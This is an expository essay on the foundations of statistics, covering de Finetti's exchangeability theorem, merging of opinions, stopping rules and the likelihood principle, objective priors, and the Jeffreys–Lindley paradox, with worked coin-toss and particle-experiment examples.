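Someone who prices every ticket in an infinite lottery at 0 is open to a Dutch book, because they are willing to give all the tickets away and will then have to pay the prize to whoever holds the winning number. But this takes infinitely many bets, which nobody can place. Infinite packages are peculiar even in theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve eat as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she does, so Eve makes no mistake about any single piece, yet taking them all is a disaster.

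A stronger objection to de Finetti concerns learning. Suppose two such lotteries take place independently, and somebody writes the winning numbers on two cards. If you turn over the first card and see 8, you become certain that the second number is greater, because only finitely many numbers are 8 or less. The same reasoning applies to any number on either card, so you know before looking that whichever card you turn over first, you will become certain that the other number is greater. Countable additivity rules out such cases.

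Starting with a finite problem and taking the limit last, as Jaynes does, avoids the conflict. If each lottery has a million tickets, seeing an 8 makes it almost certain that the other number is greater, but you will almost never see a number as small as 8.

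## Exchangeability: how personal belief makes use of frequencies

Statisticians studying a bent coin usually say that it has an unknown probability of heads, that the tosses are independent, and that the share of heads in many tosses is a good estimate of that probability. De Finetti could accept none of this as it stands, because he held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so the coin has no unknown probability to estimate. Yet he, like almost everyone, would have changed his betting prices after seeing 80 heads in 100 tosses.

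Assuming independence makes the difficulty worse. Someone who thinks the tosses are independent, each with probability 1/2 of heads, will still give the next toss a probability of 1/2 after seeing 80 heads in 100. So anyone who uses earlier tosses to predict later ones does not regard them as independent.

Donald Gillies illustrates the problem in *The subjective theory* with a carefully balanced die and a decaying isotope of uranium. The isotope's probability of disintegrating within a year looks as objective as its mass. Ramsey allowed a second kind of probability for such cases. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, kept to one kind and explained the apparent objectivity by a feature of people's opinions now called exchangeability.

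### Three tosses

An opinion about a series is exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. For three tosses, this means that HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable, and so are HTT, THT and TTH. Here is one such opinion:

| Number of heads | Sequences | Probability of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | HHH | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 0.10 | 0.30 |
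| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0 | TTT | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Each toss, taken alone, has probability 0.58 of landing heads (for the first toss, 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.08). The probability that the first two both land heads is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. After one head, the probability of another is 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69, and after two heads it is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This person learns from the frequency of heads, although the table contains no unknown probability.

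Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* defines an infinite sequence as exchangeable if every finite selection from it is exchangeable.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose somebody has an exchangeable opinion about an infinite series of tosses. De Finetti proved that their probabilities are exactly those of a person who thinks that the tosses are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias θ (theta), and that some values of θ are more probable than others. In symbols,

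P(a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses) = weighted average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k),

where the average runs over all values of θ from 0 to 1, and the weights depend on the person.

To see why, suppose the person learns that 600,000 of a million tosses are heads, but not which ones. All the arrangements are equally probable to them, so the first few tosses are like balls drawn without replacement from an urn in which 60 per cent are white. With so many balls, it hardly matters whether we put each one back. The probability that the first two tosses are heads is 0.6 × 599,999/999,999, which is almost exactly 0.6 × 0.6, the value for independent tosses with a bias of 0.6. Before learning the number of heads, the person averages over the possible shares of heads, weighting each by how probable they think it is. The weights are therefore opinions about the share of heads in a very long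 run of tosses.

The weights on the possible biases behave like a prior. Suppose somebody puts half the weight on a bias of 0.2 toward heads and half on 0.8. The first toss has probability 0.5 of landing heads. If it does, Bayes' theorem multiplies each weight by its bias, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The probability of a second head is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. But exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that predictions will match the observed frequency. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, this person would predict heads with probability 0.8, because they gave no weight to any bias near 0.6. Someone who spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1 follows the rule of succession and predicts 601/1,002, or about 0.6.

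### Finite series

The theorem can fail for a finite series. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and we draw both without replacement. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no set of weights on the possible biases gives these probabilities, as *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach* (2023) points out for an equivalent pair of variables. Two white balls are impossible, so all the weight would have to be on a bias of 0 towards white. Two black balls are also impossible, so all the weight would also have to be on a bias of 1.

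An opinion like this cannot be extended to a long exchangeable series. At least two of any three draws must match in colour, so if the draws are exchangeable, each pair matches with probability at least 1/3. For ten draws the minimum is 4/9, and for an infinite series it is 1/2, the value for independent tosses of a fair coin.

In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed how quickly the difficulty shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If n results are exchangeable and each can take c values, the probability of any event involving only the first k results differs by at most 2ck/n from its value under some mixture of independent trials. For 10 tosses out of 10,000, the difference is at most 4 × 10/10,000 = 0.004. If each result can take infinitely many values, the bound is k(k − 1)/n, which is 0.009 in this example. Both bounds are small only when k is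 much smaller than n, so they don't help with two draws from an urn of two.

### What became of the unknown bias?

De Finetti took the theorem to show that we can do without unknown chances. A subjectivist can still calculate with θ, but the opinions about tosses come first, and θ is a convenient summary of them. In a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*, he called the theorem "a bridge connecting this new approach with the old". Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, recommends it to subjectivists for the same reason, as a way to understand what statisticians mean by parameters, priors and likelihoods.

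De Finetti's theorem is about infinite series, and the usual objection is that nobody ever observes one. Kolmogorov made this objection against von Mises, and Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, finds it hard to disagree with him. But Vovk thinks the theorem still applies if we watch results arrive one by one, with no fixed stopping point, and regard all the possible future results as exchangeable.

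On the logical view, exchangeability follows from indifference between labels when the premise gives the same information about every toss, as in Swanson's version of the principle of indifference. This explains why people with the same information should agree that the tosses are exchangeable, which de Finetti leaves to personal judgement. It does not determine the weights, so the logical theorist still needs one of the disputed rules for choosing a prior.

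Followers of Jaynes can also interpret θ without infinite series. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) divides the context of a problem into possible "circumstances". For example, a coin might be slightly bent, badly bent or not bent, and each circumstance would support heads to a different degree. The apparent unknown probability is then an ordinary unknown fact about the coin.

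For a frequentist, "independent tosses with a fixed bias" is a claim about the coin and the person tossing it, and it can be false whatever anyone believes. Vovk shows that on infinite series, any test that rejects this claim also rejects exchangeability, and vice versa. On a series of fixed length, the claim is much stronger than exchangeability. If seven cards numbered 1 to 7 are shuffled and dealt out, the results are exchangeable and certain to be all different. Seven independent draws from one fixed distribution would give each of those numbers once with probability at most 7!/7^7, or 0.6 per cent. With two outcomes the gap is smaller. Dealing out a shuffled pack of 500 red and 500 black cards always gives 500 of each, while 1,000 independent tosses give exactly 500 heads with probability at most 2.5 per cent.

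Frequentists can use exchangeability without any weights. Suppose 20 waiting times are exchangeable and no two are equal. The last is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the longest with probability 1/20. After seeing 19, we can therefore predict that the next will be no longer than the longest so far, and this method is wrong 5 per cent of the time. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which is now popular in machine learning. Like Neyman's error rates, the 5 per cent is a property of the method, and it depends on the waiting times being exchangeable.

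### When the order matters

A machine makes 100 parts in four batches of 25, and the batches contain 1, 4, 9 and 16 faulty parts, in that order. Someone with an exchangeable opinion and evenly spread weights gives a probability of 31/102, or about 0.30, that the next part is faulty. They would give the same probability if the batches had come in the opposite order. Most people would look at the last batch and give a higher one.

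A frequentist can test the assumption by shuffling. If we put the 100 results in random order, the last 25 contain 16 or more faults about once in 23,000 shuffles, so the trend is very unlikely to be an accident. A person whose opinion is strictly exchangeable can't learn about the trend through Bayes' theorem, because their opinion about the remaining results stays exchangeable however many they have seen.

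A subjectivist has to allow for trends before seeing the data. Suppose they had given a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that each batch has its own fault rate, unrelated to the others, with a uniform prior on each rate. The results are about 4,900 times as probable under this hypothesis as under full exchangeability, so its probability rises to 0.98. The probability that another part from the fourth batch is faulty becomes 0.62. Order still makes no difference within a batch. *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’* (2015) uses this weaker assumption of exchangeability within groups but not between them to draw conclusions about populations from samples.

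Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that a reasonable opinion would be exchangeable even for coins. If the first 20 tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads, he thinks heads is more likely than tails on the next toss, but not if the same ten heads and ten tails come in an irregular order. An exchangeable opinion must give heads the same probability after both series. Weaker symmetries don't help, because he also allows for processes in which each toss depends on the one before.

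His repair is to give some weight to a finite list of simple patterns. The rest of the opinion can still be a mixture of independent tosses, so the person is undecided between some patterns and some biases. The patterns need very little weight. Someone who begins with a one-in-a-million probability of perfect alternation, and spreads the rest evenly over the biases, will give alternation a probability of about 0.8 after the 20 tosses, and heads on the next toss about 0.9.

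This repair keeps de Finetti's theorem but makes it less central. The person now has to decide in advance which patterns to take seriously, and any they leave out will never get any weight. De Finetti would add that an opinion that leaves a pattern out is not false, only one that other people don't share. That seems too generous for the machine, where the shuffling test finds something that anyone with the records can check.

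### Does evidence bring agreement?

Statisticians often describe the weights by a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Beta(1,1) spreads the weight evenly, and Beta(20,5) concentrates it around 0.8. After k heads in n tosses, the next toss lands heads with probability (a + k)/(a + b + n), so a and b act like heads and tails already seen, much as λ did in Carnap's formula. When their priors are called arbitrary, subjectivists often reply that people with different priors come to agree as data accumulate.

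| Data | Beta(1,1) | Beta(20,5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.500 | 0.560 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.507 |

Ten tosses leave the two people far apart, but a thousand bring them within a percentage point of each other.

It is easier for two people to agree about the next toss than about all future tosses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic, who starts with a probability of 0.11 for heads, and an optimist, who starts with 0.89. After 386 heads in 600 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are about 0.635 and 0.647. But on some questions about all future tosses, such as whether the long-run share of heads will be above a certain value near 0.64, their probabilities still differ by 0.23.

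In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases. Suppose two people see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' theorem, and whatever the first gives probability 0, the second does too. Then the second person must be certain that the largest gap between their probabilities, over all questions about the future, will shrink towards 0. If they give probability 0 to exactly the same things, both must be certain of it. The theorem gives no bound on how long this will take.

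Because of its assumption about probability 0, the theorem guarantees agreement only between people who already agree about what to rule out. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another has a Beta(1,1) prior. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first gives the next toss a 0.50 probability of heads and the second gives it 0.70. No further tosses will change the first person's prediction. Both people are coherent, but the theorem doesn't apply to them, because a long-run share of heads of exactly 1/2 has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

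The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns what people expect, which is different from what will happen. A Beta prior gives probability 0 to every exact long-run share, including 0.65, the bias of the coin in QuantEcon's simulation, so the theorem does not cover that coin. QuantEcon instead explains the agreement in its simulation with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the two posteriors approach the same normal curve.

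Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, call the assumption "heavy-handed". When they relax it, a Bayesian must be certain only that the two people will eventually either agree or become completely opposed.

They also show that shared evidence can move people's probabilities further apart. Suppose two people agree that a coin is fair and unrelated to some claim G, to which one gives a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Let A be the statement that the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Both give A a probability of 1/2. If they then see the coin land heads, A is true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for A become 0.1 and 0.9. A defender can say that the toss only revealed their existing disagreement about G, but Nielsen and Stewart have other examples in which the overall disagreement grows.

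### Certain of one's own success

Savage and others relied on convergence to defend personal probability. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment, because Bayesians have to be certain that they will reach the truth even on problems where failure is the normal outcome.

He imagines somebody who sees an endless series of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, which eventually repeats the same block forever. Any finite string of digits can begin both a repeating series and a non-repeating one. A person counts as open-minded if no finite amount of data could fix their answer for good. We can always fool such a person by showing digits from a repeating series until they think repetition at least as likely as not,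 then switching to a non-repeating series until they change their mind, and continuing to alternate without end.

The series that fool an open-minded person in this way are "typical" in a sense that Belot takes from topology, meaning that the exceptions form a negligibly small set. Yet the person's own prior gives the whole set of these series a probability of 0, so the person can't coherently think that there is some chance of never getting the answer right. The theorems make Bayesians equally confident about estimating a coin's bias, although that problem is far easier, since anyone who gives some probability to every range of biases is practically sure to succeed, whichever bias is true.

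Belot gives a similar example about frequencies. A forecaster announces a probability of snow each day, and it snows on exactly the days when that probability is below 1/2. The forecasts never come to match the frequencies of snow, but a Bayesian forecaster must have given such a series probability 0 from the start. Belot concludes that the theorems rule out "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

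Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, answer that Belot's topological standard demands extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical series, the share of 1s never settles but keeps swinging close to 0 and close to 1. A person who treated typical series as the probable ones would have to be certain that frequencies don't stabilise, which is not modest either. This is a good reason not to read "typical" as "probable". It seems less effective against Belot's narrower point, that a person should be allowed to give their own failure to converge some probability above 0. According to *Pride and Probability*, convergence is typical for several natural classes of problems, and failure becomes typical only for some more complex ones.

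Elga argues in *Bayesian Humility* that the problem comes from countable additivity. He claims that people who reject it can be as humble as they like about their chances of reaching the truth, and that this does not make Bayesianism more subjective. De Finetti rejected it, so Belot's argument has no force against him. But he then needs further assumptions to use the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because its proof relies on countable additivity. Gong et al. object in *Ergo* that the humble opinions proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

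In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot argues that problems without guaranteed convergence also cause trouble for followers of Reichenbach, who judge methods by whether they are sure to reach the truth in the long run. He makes a similar complaint about the view, held by Keynes, that each body of evidence permits only one reasonable opinion. He argues that defenders of this view can stay consistent only by leaving many questions outside the theory of reasonable belief.

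## One set of data, three analyses: priors, stopping rules and objectivity

The three views of probability can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 12 times, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads.

Frequentists usually start with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming a hypothesis, here that the coin is fair. By a common convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant evidence against the hypothesis. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024) mentions a survey in which half of 24 physicians chose the wrong definition. The survey's own definition was also slightly wrong, because it left out the words "at least as extreme".

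Which results are at least as extreme as the observed one depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Berger imagines two scientists who watch a student collect the data and both tell her to stop after the 12th toss. One had planned on 12 tosses, while the other had planned to stop at the third tail, which happened to come on that toss.

The first scientist counts the sequences with 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. There are 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of these among the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. The second scientist counts every way of getting 9 or more heads before the third tail. This happens whenever the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, as they do in 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033, and only this second result is significant at the 5% level.

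A Bayesian starts with the probability of the data for each possible value of θ, the coin's probability of heads. If the plan was to toss 12 times, this is 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3, because 9 heads and 3 tails can come in 220 orders. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the last toss must be a tail, which leaves 55 orders and gives 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3. The factor of 220 or 55 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(10,4) under either plan.

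We can find the probability that θ is above 1/2 by using the fact that Beta(10,4) is also the distribution of the tenth smallest of 13 numbers picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The tenth smallest is below 1/2 exactly when at least ten of the 13 are, which has the same probability as getting at least ten heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin, (286 + 78 + 13 + 1)/8,192 = 0.046. The probability that the coin favours heads is therefore 0.954.

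A uniform prior gives exact fairness a probability of 0, so we need a different prior to find how probable it is that the coin is fair. Suppose someone gives fairness a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over the possible biases. The observed sequence has a probability of 1/4,096 if the coin is fair, and an average probability of 1/2,860 over the biases. The probability that the coin is fair therefore drops only from 0.50 to 0.41, although one of the scientists has statistically significant evidence against fairness.

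### Does the plan matter?

According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood function contains all the information an experiment gives about an unknown quantity, and proportional likelihood functions give the same information. Bayesians obey the principle automatically if their prior doesn't depend on the experimental plan. The principle's supporters find it absurd that an experimenter's private thoughts could change the evidence.

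Berger gives a more absurd example. A scientist takes 100 measurements, and their average is 2 standard deviations from the value the hypothesis predicts. This is significant if the scientist planned to stop at 100. But if they would have taken another 100 after a nonsignificant result, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.18 standard deviations, so they have to continue. After 200 measurements the average is 2.2 standard deviations away, which is significant unless they would have continued again if their grant were renewed. In that case, whether the existing data are significant depends on the funding decision, and the statistician has to wait for it.

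Frequentists reply that they are protecting an error rate. Someone who tests a true hypothesis at the 0.05 level after 100 measurements, and again after 200 if the first result is not significant, will reject it about 8 per cent of the time. If they test a fair coin for bias after every toss and stop at the first significant result, they are certain to get one eventually. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, argues that such a plan reduces a test's ability to detect error, so frequentists are not concerned with the experimenter's intentions.

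Bayesians have some protection against this kind of stopping. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that it guarantees a tiny p-value but is unlikely to produce a large likelihood ratio against a fair coin. This is because, if the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio behaves like the money of a gambler using one of Ville's betting strategies at fair odds, and the probability that such a gambler ever multiplies their money by 20 is at most 1/20.

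This protects only people whose prior gave fairness some probability. For someone with a uniform prior, the probability that the coin favours heads passes 0.97 whenever heads are two standard deviations ahead, so an experimenter who keeps tossing until that happens can make them nearly certain of a bias that doesn't exist. They can consistently answer that exactly fair coins have probability zero under their prior, but this won't reassure anyone who thinks such coins exist.

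The stopping rule sometimes matters to a Bayesian. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) says that we can ignore it, roughly, only if the decision to stop depends on nothing but the results so far and things such as time or money that have no bearing on θ. If somebody who had secretly examined the coin decided when to stop, their decision would be evidence about the coin.

Frequentists could also obey the likelihood principle. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) points out that tests do so if we minimise a weighted sum of the rates of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis and wrongly keeping it. Suppose that the coin is either fair or lands heads three-quarters of the time. The data are 3^9/2^12, or about 4.8, times as probable if it is biased. If the two mistakes are equally serious, we reject fairness under either plan. If wrongly rejecting fairness is five times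 as serious as wrongly keeping it, we keep it under either plan. The weights then play much the same role as a Bayesian's prior odds and losses.

### A prior that depends on the plan

Bayesians who choose their priors by a formula can lose this independence from the plan. Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same answer whichever quantity we start from, so that length and volume could not conflict as they did for the cube factory. His rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the planned experiment should determine the unknown quantity.

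One toss has a Fisher information of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and 12 tosses have 12 times as much. The square root of the information gives a prior proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is Beta(0.5, 0.5). After 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior is Beta(9.5, 3.5).

If the plan is to stop at the third tail, the expected number of tosses is 3/(1 − θ), which is 6 for a fair coin and 30 for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The Fisher information is therefore 3/(θ(1 − θ)^2), and the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1). This prior gives more weight to high values of θ, and the posterior is Beta(9.5,3).

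| Prior | Probability that the coin favours heads, 12 tosses planned | The same, stopping at the third tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Jeffreys's rule | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| Jaynes's symmetry argument | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The last row uses a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which Jaynes derived in *Prior Probabilities* from a symmetry argument that doesn't use the plan. This prior has its own drawback: the posterior does not add up to 1 until the coin has landed both ways at least once. The result, 0.967, is also 1 minus the second scientist's p-value, although the two numbers have different meanings.

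Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, found that priors from Jeffreys's rule typically depend on the experiment's plan, as do reference priors, a later refinement of the rule. One defence is that such a prior is a baseline for reporting the results of a particular experiment, which includes its plan, rather than a description of anyone's opinion beforehand.

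Berger's position in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006) fits this defence. He thinks that a completely coherent objective method for learning from data, which he sees as the aim of Jeffreys and Jaynes, is unattainable, but that we can often find the best objective way to communicate the uncertainty in a specific scenario. But objective Bayesians disagree about stopping rules too. According to *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012), another post on Mayo's blog, José Bernardo wants to match the frequentist results when the experimenter can choose when to stop, while Berger still holds that the reason for stopping is irrelevant.

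The defence is reasonable for a reporting convention, but accepting it means giving up Jaynes's requirement that the same information should lead to the same probabilities. Someone who hears that the student will stop at the third tail has learned nothing about the coin. The practical effect is small here, since the two plans differ by only 0.014.

### An interval of impossible values

Jaynes thought frequentist methods had worse problems. One of his best-known examples, from *Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals* (1976), concerns a device that cannot fail until a protective chemical runs out at some unknown time θ. After that it fails at random, on average one hour later. Three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours, so θ is at most 12.

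A frequentist might reason from the average, which is 14 hours. Since devices last one hour beyond θ on average, a natural estimate of θ is 13. In 90 per cent of samples of three, the average exceeds θ by between 0.15 and 1.83 hours. Subtracting these from 14 gives a 90 per cent confidence interval from 12.17 to 13.85, and every value in it is impossible. (Jaynes printed 12.15 to 13.83, apparently because he swapped the two margins.)

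Bowen (2023), in *How long will my machine last?*, works through the Bayesian solution with a constant prior. The likelihood is e^(θ−12) × e^(θ−14) × e^(θ−16), which is proportional to e^(3θ), for θ up to 12, and zero above that. The posterior density is therefore 3e^(3(θ−12)) for θ up to 12. The shortest interval containing 90 per cent of the posterior probability runs from 11.23, where e^(3(θ−12)) = 0.1, to 12.

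The frequentist's 90 per cent is still correct as an error rate. The average of the three failures is 2 hours after the first failure, so it must exceed θ by at least 2 hours, but the interval only includes values of θ up to 1.83 hours below the average. A gap of 2 hours or more between the average and the first failure occurs in about 1.7 per cent of samples, and these are among the 10 per cent in which the interval misses θ. *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state* (2016) gives an opposite example, with failures at 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3, for which a 95 per cent confidence interval includes every possible value of θ and so is certain to contain the true one.

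Frequentists reply that the average was a poor choice. Given the number of devices, the likelihood depends only on the time of the first failure. In 90 per cent of samples, the first of three failures comes less than 0.77 hours after θ, which gives an interval from 11.23 to 12, the same as the Bayesian interval. Frequentists can also keep the average and get this interval by conditioning on the gaps between the failures, which means counting only samples in which both gaps are 2 hours. As *Frequentism and Bayesianism* (2014) explains with a similar example, frequentists still apply the percentage to the interval, while Bayesians apply it to θ.

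Jaynes accepted that the results agree if the frequentist uses the first failure. He objected that a correct error rate is not by itself a reason to use the first failure. This seems right, and it counts against judging methods by their error rates alone, though not against a frequentist who also asks which part of the data is informative.

But that reply relies on two ideas: that we should use a statistic containing all the information about θ, and that we should judge a result by the measurement actually made. Berger illustrates the second idea with a laboratory that assigns each employee at random to a new instrument, whose errors have variance 1, or an old one, whose errors have variance 3. An employee who knows they have the new instrument should report a variance of 1, not the average of 2.

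In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that these two principles together imply the likelihood principle, so anyone who accepts both must ignore the stopping plan. Berger recalls that this result was a shock, because almost everyone accepted the premises and many rejected the conclusion. Mayo has disputed the proof. Birnbaum later turned against the likelihood principle, and *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”* (2015) quotes his reason, which was that it permits interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability".

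### A hundred million particles

People with different priors often come to agree as data accumulate, but they may not when the question is whether a quantity has one exact value.

In 1987 Robert Jahn and colleagues reported an experiment in which people tried to influence particles by thought. Each particle passed through a quantum gate and came out as one of two types, which physics predicts are equally probable. Of 104,490,000 particles, 52,263,471 were of one type, a share of about 0.50018. That is 18,471 more than half. The standard deviation is 5,111, so the excess is 3.6 standard deviations and the p-value is 0.0003, which the experimenters took as highly significant evidence of an effect.

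In 1990 William Jefferys reanalysed the data, giving a probability of 1/2 to "no effect" and spreading the other half evenly over all shares from 0 to 1. If there is an effect, every count from 0 to 104,490,000 is then equally probable, at about 1 in 104 million. If there is none, the observed count has a probability of about 1 in 8.8 million, which is 12 times greater, so the probability of no effect rises to 0.92.

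This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. With the same p-value and the same prior, a sample of 10,000 particles would give "no effect" a probability of about 0.10, and a sample of a million would give it about 0.54. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) states the general result that if the p-value stays fixed while the sample grows, the evidence for the exact hypothesis grows without limit for almost any prior.

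Berger thinks that neither analysis of the particles is satisfactory. If thought could push the share near 0 or 1, someone would probably have noticed, so the uniform prior is unreasonable. He considers priors that spread the possible effects evenly over a narrower range around 1/2:

| Largest effect considered possible, either way | Posterior probability of no effect |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
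| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.002 | about 0.05 |
| 0.00024 | 0.006 |

The last row gives the lowest probability that any prior of this kind can produce, and it is still 21 times the p-value. But a Bayesian has to choose the range before seeing the data, and Berger doubts that anyone would have picked a range narrow enough to give strong evidence of an effect.

More data would not remove this dependence on the prior. Unless the range is already very narrow, halving it doubles the odds in favour of an effect, whatever the sample size. If we let the range grow without limit, "no effect" becomes certain whatever the data are, as the statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957. The constant priors that work well for estimating a position are therefore useless here. They do not add up to 1, so we can multiply them by any number, and doing so changes the result of the test.

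Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argues that the conflict is between statistical and practical significance. People test an exact value when they mean a small range of acceptable values. Here the estimated effect is less than 2 extra particles in 10,000, and if we call anything so small "no effect", both sides can agree that it is real but negligible. This answer works well for most applications but less well for psychokinesis, because any effect at all would overturn a good deal of physics, although a tiny equipment fault would be a likelier explanation. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) adds that the paradox remains if the test uses a narrow enough range instead of an exact value.

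Other proposals change the prior or expect less of Bayesian inference. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the paradox by building priors that are indifferent to the sample size. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) treats Bayesian inference as an analogy and argues that the paradox arises when people stretch it beyond the point of being useful.

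### What each side calls objective

Jaynes held in *Prior Probabilities* that a prior is objective if it does not depend on the user's personality. He thought personal probability belonged to psychology and had "no place in applied statistics". An engineer's opinion about a machine deserves respect if it rests on calculations of stress and wear, but then the analysis should use those facts and not the opinion. The particle experiment shows how hard Jaynes's standard can be to meet, because what physicists know about particles and minds doesn't clearly favour a range of 0.01 over one of 0.002.

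For frequentists, a method is objective if anyone can check how often it goes wrong. Objective Bayesian methods can meet this standard too. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman asked Berger for a 95 per cent interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease, using only samples that showed how common the disease is and how often the test errs. Berger suggested Jeffreys's rule and tested the result by simulation. Ideally, such an interval misses the true value 2.5 per cent of the time on each side. In one case, with samples of 20, the Bayesian interval missed 2.8 and 2.4 per cent of the time on the two sides, compared with 0.04 and 4.4 per cent for a standard frequentist method.

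Error rates also depend on assumptions. In *Comment on articles by Berger and Goldstein* (2006), Kadane objects that frequentists need independent events, and that whether events are independent is a subjective judgement. Frequentists can test for some kinds of dependence, as with the shuffling test on the machine's faulty parts, but not for all of them. In *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, Fienberg makes a similar point about the likelihood, which depends on a choice of model, and calls the search for the objective prior fruitless.

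Berger agrees that choosing a model is subjective and usually affects the answer more than choosing a prior. He leaves model choice out of the debate partly because people regard models as testable. He defends the word "objective" on practical grounds, since scientists often turn to statistics for an objective check on their work, and regulators prefer methods that don't depend on the opinions of a drug company's staff. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), he adds that it is good to keep prior opinions separate from the information in the data as far as possible. He believes an expert witness in an American court cannot quote the probability of guilt but can say how strongly the evidence favours one side.

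Goldstein (2006), who defends subjective Bayesian analysis, would call a conclusion "objective" only if any reasonable prior would lead to it. By this standard, objectivity depends on the data as well as the method. The conclusion that the coin favours heads is not objective after the 12 tosses, because its probability is 0.954 with the uniform prior but only about 0.72 with a Beta(50,50) prior, which represents near certainty that the coin is close to fair. After 900 heads and 300 tails, the conclusion would be practically certain with either prior. Goldstein's standard is the easiest of these to apply, though people still have to agree on which priors are reasonable.

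Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, would replace the word "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. These goals can support one another. For example, a statistician might report the stopping plan, the p-value and the results for several priors, with a reason for each prior. Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, doubt that new terms will make the subjective side of statistics clearer to everyday users.

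The proposal makes it easier to say what is wrong with a particular analysis, but it does not settle the old disagreement. Statisticians who openly report both a p-value of 0.0003 and a posterior probability of 0.92 for the same hypothesis still have to decide what to tell their readers about it.

### Choosing priors in practice

Few statisticians follow one philosophy throughout. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), an introduction for students and researchers, lists personal beliefs, expert judgement, historical information and deliberately vague assumptions as possible sources of a prior.

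Berger's experience suggests why vague priors are popular. He worked on a study of cars' fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities. Some had no data, so the statisticians asked engineers for their opinions. This took expensive training, and the distributions that different experts gave almost never overlapped. For most of the quantities, Berger and his colleagues used objective priors and saved the engineers' time for building the model. In another study, astronomers had carefully estimated the size of their own measurement errors, but the data suggested that the variances were two to four times as large as they thought.

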